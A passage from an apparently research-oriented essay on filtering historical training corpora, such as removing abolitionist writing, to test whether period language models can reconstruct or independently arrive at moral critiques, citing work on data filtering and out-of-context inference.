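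The researcher can at least measure the filter's effect by testing how well each base model predicts suffragist and abolitionist passages absent from both corpora. It would be wise to repeat this test after every later stage of training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that removing discussion of AI from a model's training text, on top of adding favourable examples, brought only marginal gains, which shrank after post-training. If the two period models also become similar after instruction tuning, comparing them will reveal little about where a critique came from.

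#### Reconstructing the missing side

A model might also infer what the missing critics wrote. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) reports that language models pieced together facts that no single training document stated. One model identified an unnamed city as Paris from indirect clues and used this to answer further questions. A corpus full of replies to abolitionists likewise contains many clues about what abolitionists believed. For example, removing "It is false that" from "It is false that the slave is robbed of his labour" leaves the accusation being denied.

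Such a model would be inferring what other people had argued rather than what follows from its own beliefs. Deleting the replies too would remove much of the period's case for slavery and leave the model with fewer beliefs to find inconsistent.

The best way around this is probably to choose practices that nobody at the time attacked, since such practices drew few replies. Text matching and the stance classifier could help find them. But people write little about what they take for granted, so a period model's training data may contain only passing mentions of these practices, and the model needs more than that to recognize that a practice conflicts with anything.
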